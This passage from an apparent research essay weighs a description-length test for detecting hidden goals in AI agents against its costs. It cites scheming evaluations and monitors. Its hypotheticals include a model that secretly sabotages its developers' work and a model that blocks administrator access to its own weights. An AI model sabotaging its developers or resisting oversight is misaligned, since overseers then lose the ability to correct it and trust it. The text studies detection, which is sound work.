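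A result that favors a device would be useful in itself. If a 300-bit rule such as "retry the last command with more permissions" predicts an agent's actions as well as any goal does, investigators have less reason to suspect a hidden plan, and the developer knows what to fix. Coding models have made it cheap to search for such rules. The $50,000 in the estimate is an eighth of what METR used on a single incident.

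The hardest accounting problem also disappears in the comparisons that developers would find most useful. These are whether a new checkpoint pursues something the previous one did not, and which of two goals explains an incident. If the planner is fixed, its description length is the same on both sides of each comparison and cancels out. According to Apollo Research, tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A score that evaluators can compute throughout training would be useful in such cases.

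Language models may also be simpler inside than their size suggests. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (forum user testingthewaters, 2026) summarises results from the company Goodfire, in which removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9 percent and most neurons had a single describable function. Nobody outside the companies that build frontier models knows whether this holds for their unpublished designs. If it does, the device accounts of these models could be much shorter.

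### The case for abandoning the test

Few developers need to test whether a product they sell as an agent is one. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong evaluations find no propensity to do so, that the model never attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect subversive reasoning. A description-length test could contribute to the claim about evaluations, but it adds almost nothing to the other three.

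Rare behaviour is a worse problem, because total description length depends mostly on what a model does all the time. Suppose a model has a hidden goal that leads it to sabotage its developers' work once in a million choices. An account that leaves out the goal has to record each act of sabotage as an exception, which takes 20 bits for its position and about 3 for the action. Adding a 100-character sentence about the goal takes 800 bits. The account without the goal would therefore be shorter, and so do better on the test, until the model had committed about 35 acts of sabotage, long after a sensible investigator would have noticed.

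The result still depends heavily on the choice of code. In the table of three treatments, the same log put the goal ahead by 580,000 bits or the device ahead by 80 billion, depending on which description had to include the planner. Rajcic and Søgaard add that both behavioural and internal tests depend on someone being able to list the possible goals. They mention a language model that tries to block administrator access to its own weights. A tester would have to decide whether delaying access counts, or blocking it only for some people, and each version is a different goal with a different length.

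Finally, the test would take up the time of the few people who have access to frontier models. They could instead work on monitors that look for sabotage directly, or on experiments that put two specific goals in conflict. Such experiments, like the one with the permeable wall in CoinRun, don't need a planner, a device list or a code. This objection seems decisive against testing a whole model, but it is much weaker against testing an incident with thousands of logged actions, which nobody can safely repeat as an experiment.
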